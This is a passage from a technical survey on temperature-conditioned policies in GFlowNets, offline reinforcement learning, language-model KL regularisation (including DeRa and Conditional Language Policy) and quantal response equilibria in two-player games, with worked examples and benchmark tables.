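The network takes log τ as input, and training samples the temperature τ log-uniformly between 0.01 and 1. A small network maps log τ to a vector that rescales and shifts the activations in every layer of the main network, so the temperature can affect each layer directly instead of entering only at the first.

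Estimating log Z caused problems because its value varied from tens to thousands between programs, and an error in the estimate can make an update change a path's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy gives a path a log-probability of −2 when the correct value is −3. Training should make the path less likely, but if the estimate of log Z is too low by 1.5, the target becomes −1.5 and the update makes the path more likely.

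Zhang, Rainone and colleagues avoided learning an estimate of log Z. Rearranging the trajectory balance equation gives a value of log Z for each path, and at the correct solution all paths for the same program and temperature give the same value. Their loss is the variance of these values over a batch of 100 paths. With this loss, schedules improved earlier in training than with a network that predicted log Z, and the final schedules were faster. Since log Z equals the soft value of the start state divided by τ, this also avoids learning a quantity that varies widely with temperature. Every path in a batch must share one temperature, but the researchers saw no benefit from mixing temperatures in early experiments.

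They also compared conditioning with training at a single temperature. A network trained only at 0.01 found worse schedules for new programs than one trained only at 0.03, although 0.01 rewards good schedules more strongly. A conditioned network trained between 0.01 and 1, then used at 0.01, found the best schedules, so training at higher temperatures improved results at the lowest one.

The main results come from sampling 1,000 schedules at τ = 0.005, half the lowest training temperature, and keeping the 100 that did best in the simulation. PPO did slightly better in the simulation, with a speedup of 3.28 against the GFlowNet's 3.21. In a second model of the hardware, with slow data transfer between devices, the GFlowNet's schedules achieved a speedup of 1.78 and PPO's 1.38, and PPO's results varied much more between runs. This comparison supports sampling diverse schedules, but doesn't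 separate the effect of the temperature input from the rest of the method.

### Concatenating the temperature or scaling the logits

A year later, Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, compared ways of giving the temperature to the network. The conventional design joins a vector representing β to the vector representing the state, and the network computes logits from both. Their alternative, Logit-GFN, computes logits from the state alone and divides them by a learned positive number f(β):

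P_F(s′ | s, β) ∝ exp(logit(s, s′)/f(β)).

The function f is a small network with one input and one output. The experiments also include a combined design, which includes β in the state network and scales the logits. All three designs learn log Z as a function of β and train on relabelled data. For each stored construction path, the algorithm draws new values of β and computes the trajectory balance loss at those values.

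The cleanest test used grids small enough to compare the samples with the exact target distribution. Kim and colleagues trained with β between 1 and 3 and tested up to 5. For comparison, they trained a separate network at each β. On a three-dimensional grid with 32 positions per side, the errors were (in units of 10⁻⁵, lower is better):

| Design | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 (untrained) | β = 5 (untrained) |
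|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 3.61 | 2.38 | 1.49 | 1.28 | 1.96 |
| Scaled logits only | 3.93 | 2.78 | 2.13 | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| Concatenation only | 3.62 | 2.47 | 1.48 | 2.93 | 5.51 |
| Separate network for each β | 3.69 | 2.48 | 5.36 | 5.37 | 5.36 |

Within the trained range, concatenation was about as accurate as the combined design, and scaling alone was the least accurate of the conditioned networks. Scaling alone was more accurate than concatenation only at the untrained values, although the paper describes both versions of Logit-GFN as more accurate than concatenation. At β = 5, the error with concatenation was more than double that of either scaled design. Results on a four-dimensional grid were similar, except that the separate networks still worked at β = 3 and failed from β = 4.

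The separate networks did worse than the conditioned ones at β = 4 and 5, even though they could specialise and the conditioned networks were never trained at those values. This agrees with the scheduling result that a very selective target is hard to learn from scratch, because few samples have any noticeable reward.

The other four tasks were closer to applications. In two, the generator assembled small molecules from blocks, either to maximise an electronic property (QM9) or to bind a protein (sEH). In the other two, it wrote sequences to bind a given target, using 8 letters of DNA (TFBind8) or 14 of RNA. The generator proposed 32 objects in each round, and the researchers counted the distinct high-reward objects it had found. With three training runs per method, Logit-GFN found more than an unconditional GFlowNet, the concatenated design, three reinforcement learning algorithms and a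 sampling method built for molecules. Adding concatenation to Logit-GFN made little difference on these tasks.

On three of the four tasks, the temperature-conditioned network needed four or five updates per round, while the unconditional network used one. Extra updates alone did not explain the gain, because the unconditional network still did worse when Kim and colleagues gave it more of them. Logit-GFN also did better on graph problems. In the search for large sets of unconnected points in small graphs, its best sets averaged 19.2 points, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary GFlowNet.

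They then varied how the generator chose β when proposing objects. It found similar numbers of good objects with uniform sampling and with two rules that favoured high or low values, and slightly more with a bell-shaped distribution. These results are weak evidence against log-uniform sampling because the ranges of β were narrow, whereas the scheduling model's temperatures varied a hundredfold. Between 1 and 3, a log-uniform rule puts 63 per cent of its draws below 2, compared with 50 per cent for a uniform rule.

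Changing the distribution of β over time mattered more. Sampling β uniformly worked less well than moving gradually from low β to high β, so that the generator explored first and concentrated later. The opposite order started fast and then stalled.

### Why scaling alone is not enough

Dividing the logits by f(β) preserves the order of the actions in every state, as rescaling a finished policy does, even where the correct order changes with β. Suppose the first step of a construction leads either to one object with a reward of 2 or to a group of ten objects with a reward of 1 each. The correct probability of choosing the single object is 2^β/(2^β + 10), which is 0.17 at β = 1 and 0.76 at β = 5. The more likely choice switches from the group to the single object at β ≈ 3.3, and scaling alone cannot reproduce that switch.

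A second restriction applies even when no preference switches. Every state shares the same f(β), so if cooling doubles the log-odds in one state, it doubles them in all states. If the example also includes a state where the generator chooses between single objects with rewards of 2 and 1, the correct log-odds there are β log 2, which double between β = 4 and β = 8. At the first step, the correct log-odds are β log 2 − log 10, which rise almost sevenfold over the same range, from 0.47 to 3.24, so no single f(β) fits both states.

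Training can fit the logits and f as well as possible across the whole range, but it cannot remove either restriction. This helps explain why scaling alone was the least accurate conditioned design at β = 3 on both grids.

The combined design has neither restriction, because its logits can change with β before the scaling. A conditioned soft value function over a finite set of actions already has this form. The critic takes τ as an input and the softmax divides the critic's output by τ, so the logits are Q(s, a, τ)/τ. This division accounts for most of the change in sharpness, so the critic only has to learn how the action-values change, and these converge to finite limits as τ approaches zero. An actor that outputs a Gaussian directly has no built-in division and must learn how its spread depends on temperature.

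### Between and beyond the trained temperatures

Interpolation is the easier case. Zhang, Rainone and colleagues prove that if a sequence of rewards converges to a limit, any flow for the limiting reward can be approached by flows for the rewards in the sequence. Small changes in temperature therefore never require an abrupt change in the flow, so it is reasonable to train one network to represent the flows at all temperatures. On the grids, the designs with a temperature input to the state network matched or beat specialists at β = 2, even though those designs were rarely trained at exactly that value.

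Continuity does not ensure that a network will be accurate outside its training range. At τ = 0.005, half the training minimum, the scheduling model's samples had higher speedups than at warmer settings and clustered more tightly, as they should. But on the logarithmic scale that the network receives, this setting is outside the range by only 15 per cent of the range's width. The researchers found that ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, worked better over wide temperature ranges than the smoother functions common in diffusion models. They suspect this is because ReLU networks tend to continue in a straight line outside their training data.

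Kim and colleagues extrapolated much further. On the two sequence tasks, they trained with β between 10 and 50 on fixed datasets of mediocre or random examples, then generated sequences at β up to 5,000. Logit-GFN produced sequences with higher rewards than any in the data. The concatenated network often produced good sequences too, but its output changed little with β, and the separate networks got worse at high β. However, they measured the reward of the samples, which any method that sharpens a reasonable policy will tend to raise. They compared the whole distribution with the correct one only in the grid tests, where β went no higher than 5.

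The two-step problem from the previous section, where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.9 + τ log 10, shows how extrapolation can go wrong. Suppose a network has learned this exactly for temperatures of 0.1 and above, and a user asks for τ = 0.01. The result depends on how the network continues below 0.1:

| Continuation below τ = 0.1 | Value of going right at τ = 0.01 | Behaviour at τ = 0.01 |
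|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1.13 | Almost always right |
| Straight line in log τ | 0.60 | Almost always left |
| Straight line in τ | 0.92 | Left 99.95% of the time |

The last row is correct. The first row amounts to sharpening the policy for τ = 0.1 and gives the wrong answer with near certainty. The logarithmic continuation gives the right choice but badly underestimates the value, and the error grows without limit as τ approaches zero. A logarithmic input is therefore useful inside the range but riskier far below it.

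A user can check extrapolated values against the general results on soft values. With an entropy bonus and finitely many actions, V never rises as the temperature falls, so below the training range it cannot exceed its value at the cold edge. V is also convex in temperature, so it lies on or above its tangent line there, whose slope is the policy's discounted entropy. In the example, these upper and lower limits are 1.13 and 0.92, which rule out 0.60 but not the constant continuation. An extrapolation can therefore pass the check and still be wrong. Where practical, it is safer to train down to the coldest temperature that anyone will use.

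### Later alternatives

The scheduling and Logit-GFN experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and the Logit-GFN networks were small, with two hidden layers of 128 or 1,024 units. *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) reports the same difficulties at both ends of the range: a very high β makes learning unstable, while a low β can slow convergence because there are so many possible molecules to search.

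*Temperature-Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2025) instead cools a model in stages. It first trains a model of molecular shapes at 1,200 kelvin, where molecules change shape easily, and then lowers the temperature step by step. Each step trains the model on samples from the previous temperature, weighted to correct for the change. The paper also tests a single model conditioned on temperature across the whole range. One part of this model learns the 1,200-kelvin distribution and is then frozen, and a second part transforms its samples for lower temperatures. By construction, the second part leaves samples unchanged at 1,200 kelvin, so learning the colder distributions cannot damage the hot one. A conditioned policy could use the same design to guarantee that it matches the reference policy at its highest temperature.

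*Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (2026) conditions its network as the scheduling model does, by rescaling and shifting activations, and learns log Z as a function of the condition. Half of each training batch is drawn uniformly from the whole candidate space, so every candidate can appear. This directly addresses the coverage problem, but uniform draws become uninformative when only a tiny fraction of candidates have appreciable reward.

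Exploration can also be controlled separately from the target's temperature. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026) adds a parameter that changes how the network learns but not the target distribution, and it improved results at every reward temperature tested. Someone who wants a wider search for good molecules may therefore not need a temperature input. The input is still needed to choose how random the finished policy is.

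## Adjusting how far a policy departs from a reference after training

The reference policy often describes existing behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, it is whatever policy produced the data. In language-model fine-tuning, it is the model before fine-tuning. At a high temperature the agent mostly imitates the reference, and at a low one it mostly follows the estimated rewards.

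The right temperature is hard to guess before training. The reward estimates are least reliable for actions that the reference rarely takes, and a low temperature lets the agent exploit their errors. A high temperature is safer but gives up much of the benefit of training. Developers usually train several policies at different temperatures and compare them, which takes a lot of compute for large models. The methods below let developers choose the temperature after training instead.

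### A family of policies from one dataset

Wang, Yang and colleagues designed FamO2O (Family Offline-to-Online RL) for agents that first learn from recorded data and then continue by acting in the environment. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Train Once, Get a Family*, start from a common way of fitting a policy to a dataset, which is to imitate the recorded actions but give more weight to the better ones. Training maximises the average, over recorded states and actions, of

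exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ) · log π(a | s, τ).

The paper writes 1/τ as β and calls it the balance coefficient. The dataset already contains each action as often as the reference policy took it, so with the exponential weight, the best policy is the reference multiplied by exp((Q − V)/τ) and renormalised, as in the earlier derivation with a reference policy.

Suppose a dataset contains two actions equally often in some state, with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. At a coefficient of 0, the fitted policy copies the dataset. At 1, the weights are 1.65 and 0.61, so the policy takes the better action 73 per cent of the time. At 5, the weights are 12.2 and 0.08, and it does so 99 per cent of the time.

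FamO2O trains two models:

- The universal model is the policy. It takes the state and the coefficient as inputs, and during offline training each sample in a batch gets a random coefficient.
- The balance model takes the state and outputs a coefficient. Its training maximises the estimated Q of the action that the universal model then produces.

The balance model also learns during the offline phase. Once online learning starts, its coefficients replace the random ones in both action selection and the weighted loss.

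In FamO2O, only the policy takes the coefficient as an input. A single Q and a single V evaluate the two models together, so a state has the same value whatever the coefficient. FamO2O therefore doesn't learn a temperature-conditioned soft value function. Its policies resemble softmaxes at different temperatures over one set of values. A network is still useful because the reference policy is unknown and the actions are continuous, so there is no simple formula to rescale.

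The balance model's training rule is useful only if the universal model fits its targets imperfectly. With a perfect fit, the average Q in a single state would rise with the coefficient at a rate equal to the variance of Q under the policy, which is never negative, so the balance model would always do best by choosing the largest coefficient. In practice, a large coefficient puts almost all the weight on a few recorded actions, and the network may fit those badly. This probably explains why intermediate coefficients can do better.

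Wang, Yang and colleagues also support state-dependent coefficients with a theorem. Capping the average KL divergence from the reference over all states gives a solution with one coefficient everywhere, while capping the divergence separately in each state gives a different coefficient in each. They prove that some set of separate caps does at least as well as the average cap. However, any separate caps with the same average also satisfy the average cap, so they can at best tie with it. A state-dependent coefficient can therefore do better only by allowing more divergence overall or by compensating for errors in the estimated values. The theorem does not cover such errors, so the case for state-dependent coefficients rests on the experiments.

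### Benchmark results and ablations

The tests used D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots, on which 0 is random performance and 100 is expert performance. Wang, Yang and colleagues added FamO2O to two existing algorithms, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), and ran each version six times. The total scores after online learning were:

| Algorithm | Tasks | Original | With FamO2O |
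|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Nine locomotion datasets | 718.3 | 772.0 |
| IQL | Six maze datasets | 428.7 | 478.3 |
| AWAC | Nine locomotion datasets | 648.4 | 714.9 |
| AWAC | Six maze datasets | 124.7 | 243.7 |

The gains were uneven. With IQL, the score on one maze dataset rose from 37.8 to 70.8, which accounted for two-thirds of the improvement on mazes. One hopping-robot dataset accounted for almost half of the improvement on locomotion. A few scores fell slightly, and AWAC still scored zero on both datasets from the largest maze.

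Three alternatives help to separate the effect of the balance model from that of conditioning. All use IQL on the locomotion datasets:

| How the coefficient is set | Total score |
|---|---|
| Balance model chooses for each state | 772.0 |
| Random choice | 730.7 |
| Gradual increase during online learning | 723.6 |
| Fixed at IQL's usual value | 718.3 |

Choosing the coefficient at random scored only slightly above ordinary IQL, whose 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 702.5 to 733.5. So most of the benefit comes from choosing the coefficient well, and training one policy on many coefficients adds little by itself. The balance model also beat every fixed coefficient the researchers tried with either algorithm.

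In a small maze built to show these choices, the data came from well-guided movement near one crossing and random movement near another. The balance model generally picked lower coefficients where the data was good, which made the agent imitate the data more closely, and higher coefficients where the data was poor.

The range of coefficients was narrow. With IQL, it was 1 to 5 for locomotion (temperatures of 0.2 to 1) and 8 to 14 for mazes (temperatures of about 0.07 to 0.125). Modest changes to these ranges made little difference, but Wang, Yang and colleagues warn against extreme values, which could lead the balance model to exploit errors in Q. They also encode the coefficient as a longer vector so that it affects the policy network's output.

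A third version extends conservative Q-learning (CQL), which makes pessimistic value estimates for actions outside the dataset. This version's policy maximises the average of βQ − log π. This is the usual entropy bonus with β as the inverse temperature, so the policy is temperature-conditioned in this report's sense. Here β ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. FamO2O also significantly improved on CQL, again with a single critic that is not conditioned on β.

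### Realigning a language model while it writes

Developers often fine-tune a language model to maximize the reward for its responses minus τ times its KL divergence from the starting model. The reward usually comes from a second model trained on human preferences. If we treat a whole response y to a prompt x as one action, the problem is a single decision, so the rescaling identity is exact.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this to change the temperature of a finished model. Suppose a developer has trained a model at τ and wants the one for τ/λ. Its probabilities are

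π(y | x, τ/λ) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π(y | x, τ)/π_ref(y | x)]^λ.

The reward does not appear in this formula because the ratio of the two models already contains it up to a constant. The method therefore also works for a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Liu, Guo and colleagues use β for the original KL weight, which is τ here. The formula gives the starting model at λ = 0 and the fine-tuned model at λ = 1. When λ is above 1, it gives a model that departs further from the starting model than the fine-tuned one does.

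Turning these proportions into probabilities requires a sum over every possible response, which is impractical. The method that they call DeRa applies the same formula to one token at a time. It runs both models on the text so far and samples the next token from

softmax(λ × fine-tuned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits).

This is no longer exact when a response is written one token at a time, because each token is one decision in a sequence and DeRa does not recompute the soft value of what may follow it.

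Suppose the starting model begins a response with A or B equally often. Responses that begin with A always earn 0.6. Those that begin with B earn 1 with probability 0.1 under the starting model, and otherwise nothing. If a developer fine-tunes at τ = 1 and then changes the temperature, the probability of beginning with B is:

| Target temperature | λ | Exact policy | DeRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.441 | 0.445 |
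| 1 | 1 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.330 | 0.293 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.439 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.845 | 0.012 |

At τ = 1, a response that begins with B ends well only 23 per cent of the time, so the fine-tuned model favours A. At τ = 0.1, a response that begins with B would almost always end well, so B is the better start. DeRa instead amplifies the fine-tuned model's preference for A and earns an average of 0.60, compared with 0.94 for the exact policy. The error is small between λ = 0 and λ = 1 because DeRa is exact at both ends.

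Large values of λ also magnify errors in the logits. At λ = 10, DeRa multiplies the fine-tuned logits by 10 and subtracts 9 times the reference logits. An error of 0.1 in one fine-tuned logit becomes an error of 1, which changes that token's odds by a factor of 2.7.

### How closely DeRa matched retrained models

Liu, Guo and colleagues first used a reward that only checked whether a summary's length was between 40 and 50. They fine-tuned a small model at τ = 0.1 and compared DeRa with models retrained at other temperatures. Both approaches produced similar rewards and length distributions. Summary quality fell as the length reward rose, since a model can satisfy this reward without summarising well.

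A harder test was summarizing Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers again fine-tuned at τ = 0.1 and used DeRa to reach temperatures between 0.2 and 0.01. A larger language model compared summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates closely followed those of the retrained models, even at λ = 10, and correctly indicated that a temperature below 0.1 would give better summaries.

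DeRa matched the retrained models less closely on a second measure, which was how often a model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. The results were close at small λ, but the gap widened as λ rose above 1. This is compatible with the first result because models can win equally often while assigning quite different probabilities to the same text.

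Very large values of λ also made the writing worse. In one task, a model had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding new claims. At λ = 0.011 it invented arguments, and at λ = 2 it rewrote the given ones correctly. At λ = 5 it copied them word for word and added stray characters. With Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model, the text began to lose coherence at λ = 10. We can't tell from these examples how much of the damage came from DeRa's approximation, since a model retrained at such a low temperature may also exploit its reward.

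Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each token. Averaging their weights leaves only one model to run, but this performed worse on Zephyr. The other option is to use DeRa to find the most promising value of λ and then retrain at that value. On Zephyr, results with DeRa suggested that λ = 0.5 would score almost as well as the original in conversation while staying closer to the starting model. When Liu, Guo and colleagues retrained at that setting, the model scored 7.23 out of 10 in conversation, compared with 7.37 for the original, and retained more of its mathematical ability.

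### Training a model to take the KL weight as an input

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, train one language model to respond to a control setting. The setting includes both the KL weight and the relative weights of several rewards. Their objective for a weighted reward R is

(1 − α)R − α × KL divergence from the starting model.

This corresponds to a temperature of τ = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.5 means τ = 1, and α = 1 leaves only the KL penalty for departing from the starting model. The objective also equals (R − τ × KL)/(1 + τ), with the same division by 1 + τ that kept soft values on a similar scale across temperatures in the previous section.

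Each training step samples a prompt, a KL weight and a set of reward weights. The model writes a response under those settings, and a policy-gradient update raises or lowers the probability of that response according to the objective. The settings change the model's parameters directly. The method stores a separate copy of some of the parameters for each reward. It averages these copies according to the reward weights, then averages the result with the starting model's parameters according to α. The rest of the network is the same for all settings.

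Liu, Guo and colleagues tried a similar method in which they averaged two finished models. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues instead train the averaged model at many settings, so training can correct averages that perform badly. They tested versions that copied the whole network, only the attention layers or only the final layer.

One experiment fixed the reward and varied the KL weight α. A model with 220 million parameters summarised news articles, and the reward mostly measured factual consistency. As α fell from 1 to 0.01, the whole-network and attention versions moved smoothly from the starting model to a strongly fine-tuned one. They traded off reward against KL divergence about as well as DeRa, and they generated text about twice as fast because they ran only one model. The final-layer version did not give an even range of trade-offs.

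That comparison shows that a conditioned model can match DeRa, which is itself an approximation, but not how closely the conditioned model matches one trained separately at each KL weight. Most of the other experiments fixed α at 0.01 and varied only the reward weights. In a test with three rewards, the whole-network version beat an average of three specialists at intermediate weights. When all the weight was on one reward, the specialist for that reward did better, so sharing a model reduced performance somewhat in that case.

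Wang, Kidambi and colleagues also give an example where mixing trained models must fail. Three responses score 1, 0 and 0.75 under one reward, and 0, 1 and 0.75 under another. With no KL penalty, a specialist model trained on one of these rewards always gives the response that scores highest under it. The third response is best when the rewards are weighted equally, but neither specialist ever produces it, so no mixture of their logits can produce it either. This problem comes from combining two rewards. With one reward and a changing KL weight, the identity for whole responses still holds, and DeRa's errors come from applying it token by token.

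### Models conditioned on risk or on several rewards

Other models with a similar control input keep the KL weight fixed. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) conditions the model on a risk level, also written α. The model maximises its average score over the worst fraction α of its responses to each prompt, a measure from finance called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The score is the reward minus the KL penalty.

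Suppose one policy scores 1 on nine responses out of ten and −9 on the tenth, while another always scores −0.5. At α = 1, the first policy is better because its average is 0. At α = 0.5, only the worst half of the responses count, and the first policy averages −1 on these, so the second is better. Lowering α gives rare failures more weight. The risk level differs from a temperature because changing it does not consistently make choices more or less random.

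Liu, Wu and colleagues trained on five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested on the four levels in between. A small gating network converts the risk level into weights for combining five sets of adjustments to the attention layers. The main experiments used a model of 70 million parameters. On a task that rewards harmless responses, the CVaR scores over five runs were:

| Policy | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
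|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| A separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Mixed logits of two neighbouring models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| One ordinary model trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |

The standard deviations were about 0.2, so the conditioned model was practically as good as the separate ones. Mixing logits was clearly worse. The rescaling identity does not justify mixing logits here, because changing the risk level does more than rescale the reward.

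The last row shows that a single cautious model did almost as well at every level, so this task is a weak test of the control input. The choice of risk level mattered more when the model had to write positive film reviews. On that task, a model trained only at α = 0.9 scored 0.29 at α = 0.2, while the conditioned model scored 0.67, although results varied considerably between runs.

The separate models in the table also used an older training algorithm. When Liu, Wu and colleagues trained separate models with their new algorithm, these scored slightly higher than the conditioned model at the risk levels used in training. This comparison gives a better estimate of how much performance is lost by sharing one model across risk levels.

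*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) conditions the model on a list of preference weights, such as 0.3 for humour and 0.7 for helpfulness, written at the start of the prompt. Training pushes up the weighted rewards and penalises the model when its average rewards are too far from the weights. The weights therefore serve both as multipliers in the combined objective and as targets for the rewards.

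The conditioned model's outputs followed the order of the preference weights perfectly on both pairs of rewards tested. Separately trained models also achieved a perfect order, but over a smaller set of weights. The conditioned model covered a larger range of good trade-offs, but it was trained with a different objective, so this result is better evidence about the objective than about how well one model can reproduce several.

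Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *HyperDPO*, likewise condition on objective weights, using a hypernetwork, which is a network that sets parameters of another network.

### Training cost, generation cost and accuracy

The methods differ in what the user can change and in where the computing cost falls:

| Method | Control setting | Training | Cost of each token or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FamO2O | Inverse temperature, chosen for each state | One run, plus a small balance model | One pass through two small networks |
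| DeRa | KL weight | One ordinary fine-tuning run | Two language-model passes |
| Wang, Kidambi and colleagues | KL weight and reward weights | One run over sampled settings | One language-model pass |
| Liu, Wu and colleagues | Risk level | One run over sampled levels | One language-model pass |
| He and colleagues | Reward weights | One run over sampled weights | One language-model pass |

Conditioning adds little time to each training step. Liu, Wu and colleagues measured 1.40 hours per 1,000 updates for their attention-based version, compared with 1.30 hours for an ordinary model with a fixed risk level. The extra parameters made up about 1 per cent of the model. Training five fixed-risk models for 1,000 updates each would take 6.5 hours. He and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 7 billion parameters on a single graphics card, using similar resources to ordinary fine-tuning for one reward.

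How the setting is supplied affects how much training the model needs. In experiments by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, the whole-network and attention versions responded well to changes in reward weights after 10,000 training steps, while the final-layer version responded less well early in training. A model that received the weights in its prompt needed about 60,000 steps and still offered a narrower range. Prompting worked better with larger models, which may help explain He and colleagues' good results.

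DeRa needs no training beyond the original fine-tuning, so it suits a developer who wants to compare a few KL weights or who only has finished models. A conditioned model requires extra training, but uses less total compute than DeRa once it has generated enough text. Averaging the parameters takes negligible time if the setting rarely changes. But a server whose many users need different settings would need a separate set of averaged parameters for each setting, whereas DeRa can apply a different λ for each user with the same two models.

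The evidence on accuracy is strongest for settings close to those used in training. DeRa's win rates matched those of retrained models, but its probabilities drifted at low temperatures. The risk-conditioned model came close to matching separately trained models at risk levels between those used in its training. None of these experiments tested whether one language model can reproduce separately trained models over a wide range of KL weights.

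### Models that choose their own sampling temperature

In 2026, researchers trained language models to set their own sampling temperature as they generate text. This temperature only rescales the next-token logits and does not change the strength of the regularization towards the starting model.

Suppose the starting model gives one of two tokens a probability of 10 per cent, and fine-tuning raises it to 50 per cent. Halving the sampling temperature leaves the even split unchanged. Halving the KL weight moves the policy further from the starting model and raises the token's probability to 90 per cent.

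A model that sets its own sampling temperature chooses a setting for each state, as FamO2O's balance model does. But FamO2O's policy has learned a different behaviour for each coefficient, and a user could override the balance model and enter a coefficient directly. A model with a learned sampling temperature has only one policy with varying randomness, even if its logits adapt during training to the temperatures it chooses, so a user cannot ask for the policy that would be optimal at another KL weight.

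## Temperature as rationality in two-player games

In the earlier sections, the agent's temperature did not affect how the environment worked. With a second player it can, because when one player becomes more careful, the other may have to change its play, and this changes which actions are best for the first. Reddi and colleagues' adversarial training is a game of this kind.

### Quantal response equilibrium

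In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is an exact best response to the other's. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced exact best responses with noisy ones. In the logit version of their quantal response equilibrium (QRE), both players use a softmax:

p(a) ∝ exp(u₁(a, q)/τ₁)

q(b) ∝ exp(u₂(b, p)/τ₂)

Here p and q are the players' policies, u₁(a, q) is player 1's expected payoff from action a when player 2 follows q, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the players' temperatures. Each policy depends on the other, so both equations must hold at once. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish.

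The softmax maximises expected payoff plus temperature times entropy. A QRE is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each player also receives a bonus for its own entropy, as *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) notes.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a small zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players choose A or B. Player 1 receives 2 if both pick A, 1 if both pick B, and −1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both pick A with probability 0.4, and player 1 earns 0.2 on average. With equal temperatures, the QRE approaches this equilibrium as the players cool:

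| Temperature of both players | Player 1 picks A | Player 2 picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 0.387 |
| 0.05 | 0.404 | 0.396 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 |

A single agent with one best action becomes deterministic as its temperature falls. In a two-player game where an opponent could exploit a predictable choice, players keep randomising even at the lowest temperatures, so a low-temperature policy can have high entropy.

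Another single-agent result that fails in games is that a hotter optimal policy never collects more reward than a colder one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so two fully rational players earn 1 each, while two random players earn 2.25 each on average.

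### Each policy depends on both temperatures

Suppose player 1 in Garrido-Merchán's game always has a temperature of 1, and only player 2's temperature changes. Solving the two equations gives:

| Player 2's temperature | Player 1 picks A | Player 2 picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Near zero | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Player 1 prefers A against a random opponent and B against a careful one, even though its own temperature is the same in both cases. "The policy at temperature 1" therefore refers to a range of policies, one for each opponent temperature. Player 1's action-values also depend on both temperatures, so the full notation is Q₁(s, a, τ₁, τ₂). A network that takes only τ₁ as an input can learn the correct policy for one fixed opponent or for one rule linking the two temperatures, such as τ₁ = τ₂, but not for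 every combination of τ₁ and τ₂.

### Several equilibria at the same temperatures

Even fixing both temperatures may not determine the policy. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. If player 2 picks A with probability q, A is worth q to player 1 and B is worth 1 − q. With both players at temperature τ,

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(2q − 1)/τ)),

and the same equation holds with p and q exchanged. An even split, p = q = 0.5, always solves both equations.

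To check for other equilibria, suppose player 2 moves slightly away from an even split. Player 1's best response moves in the same direction by 1/(2τ) times as much. Above τ = 0.5, this factor is less than 1, so repeated responses bring both players back to an even split, the only equilibrium. Below τ = 0.5, the deviation grows until the softmax levels off. At τ = 0.25, there are three equilibria, in which both players pick A with probability 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98.

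The players can follow a convention of choosing A or one of choosing B, and each earns about 0.96 under either. An even split between A and B earns 0.5 and is unstable, because any small deviation doubles with each round of responses. A player trained under one convention matches a player trained under the other only 4 per cent of the time, even though both follow a correct QRE policy for τ = 0.25. A network trained to imitate players from both groups in equal numbers would learn the even split, which neither group uses.

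When the players have different temperatures, the game has three equilibria exactly when τ₁τ₂ < 0.25. If one player is at τ = 0.25, there are therefore three equilibria when the other is also at 0.25, but only one when the other is above 1. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) describes a similar split, called a pitchfork bifurcation, in the "battle of the sexes", where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

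One way to choose among the equilibria is to start from random play at a very high temperature and follow the solution as both players' temperatures fall. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games this leads to a unique Nash equilibrium. The symmetric coordination game is an exception, because the path from random play stays at the unstable even split. If the payoff for matching on A is 1.1 instead of 1, the path leads to the A convention. The B convention is still an equilibrium at low temperatures, so a learner that starts close to it may never reach A.

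Which equilibrium the players reach can also depend on past temperatures. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, study a game in which player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 2 if both choose A, while player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 4 if both choose B. At temperatures of 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 picks A only 5 per cent of the time. If player 1's temperature rises gradually past about 1.5, this equilibrium disappears and play moves to the one remaining. When the temperature returns to 1, play does not go back to the first equilibrium, and player 1 picks A 99.7 per cent of the time.

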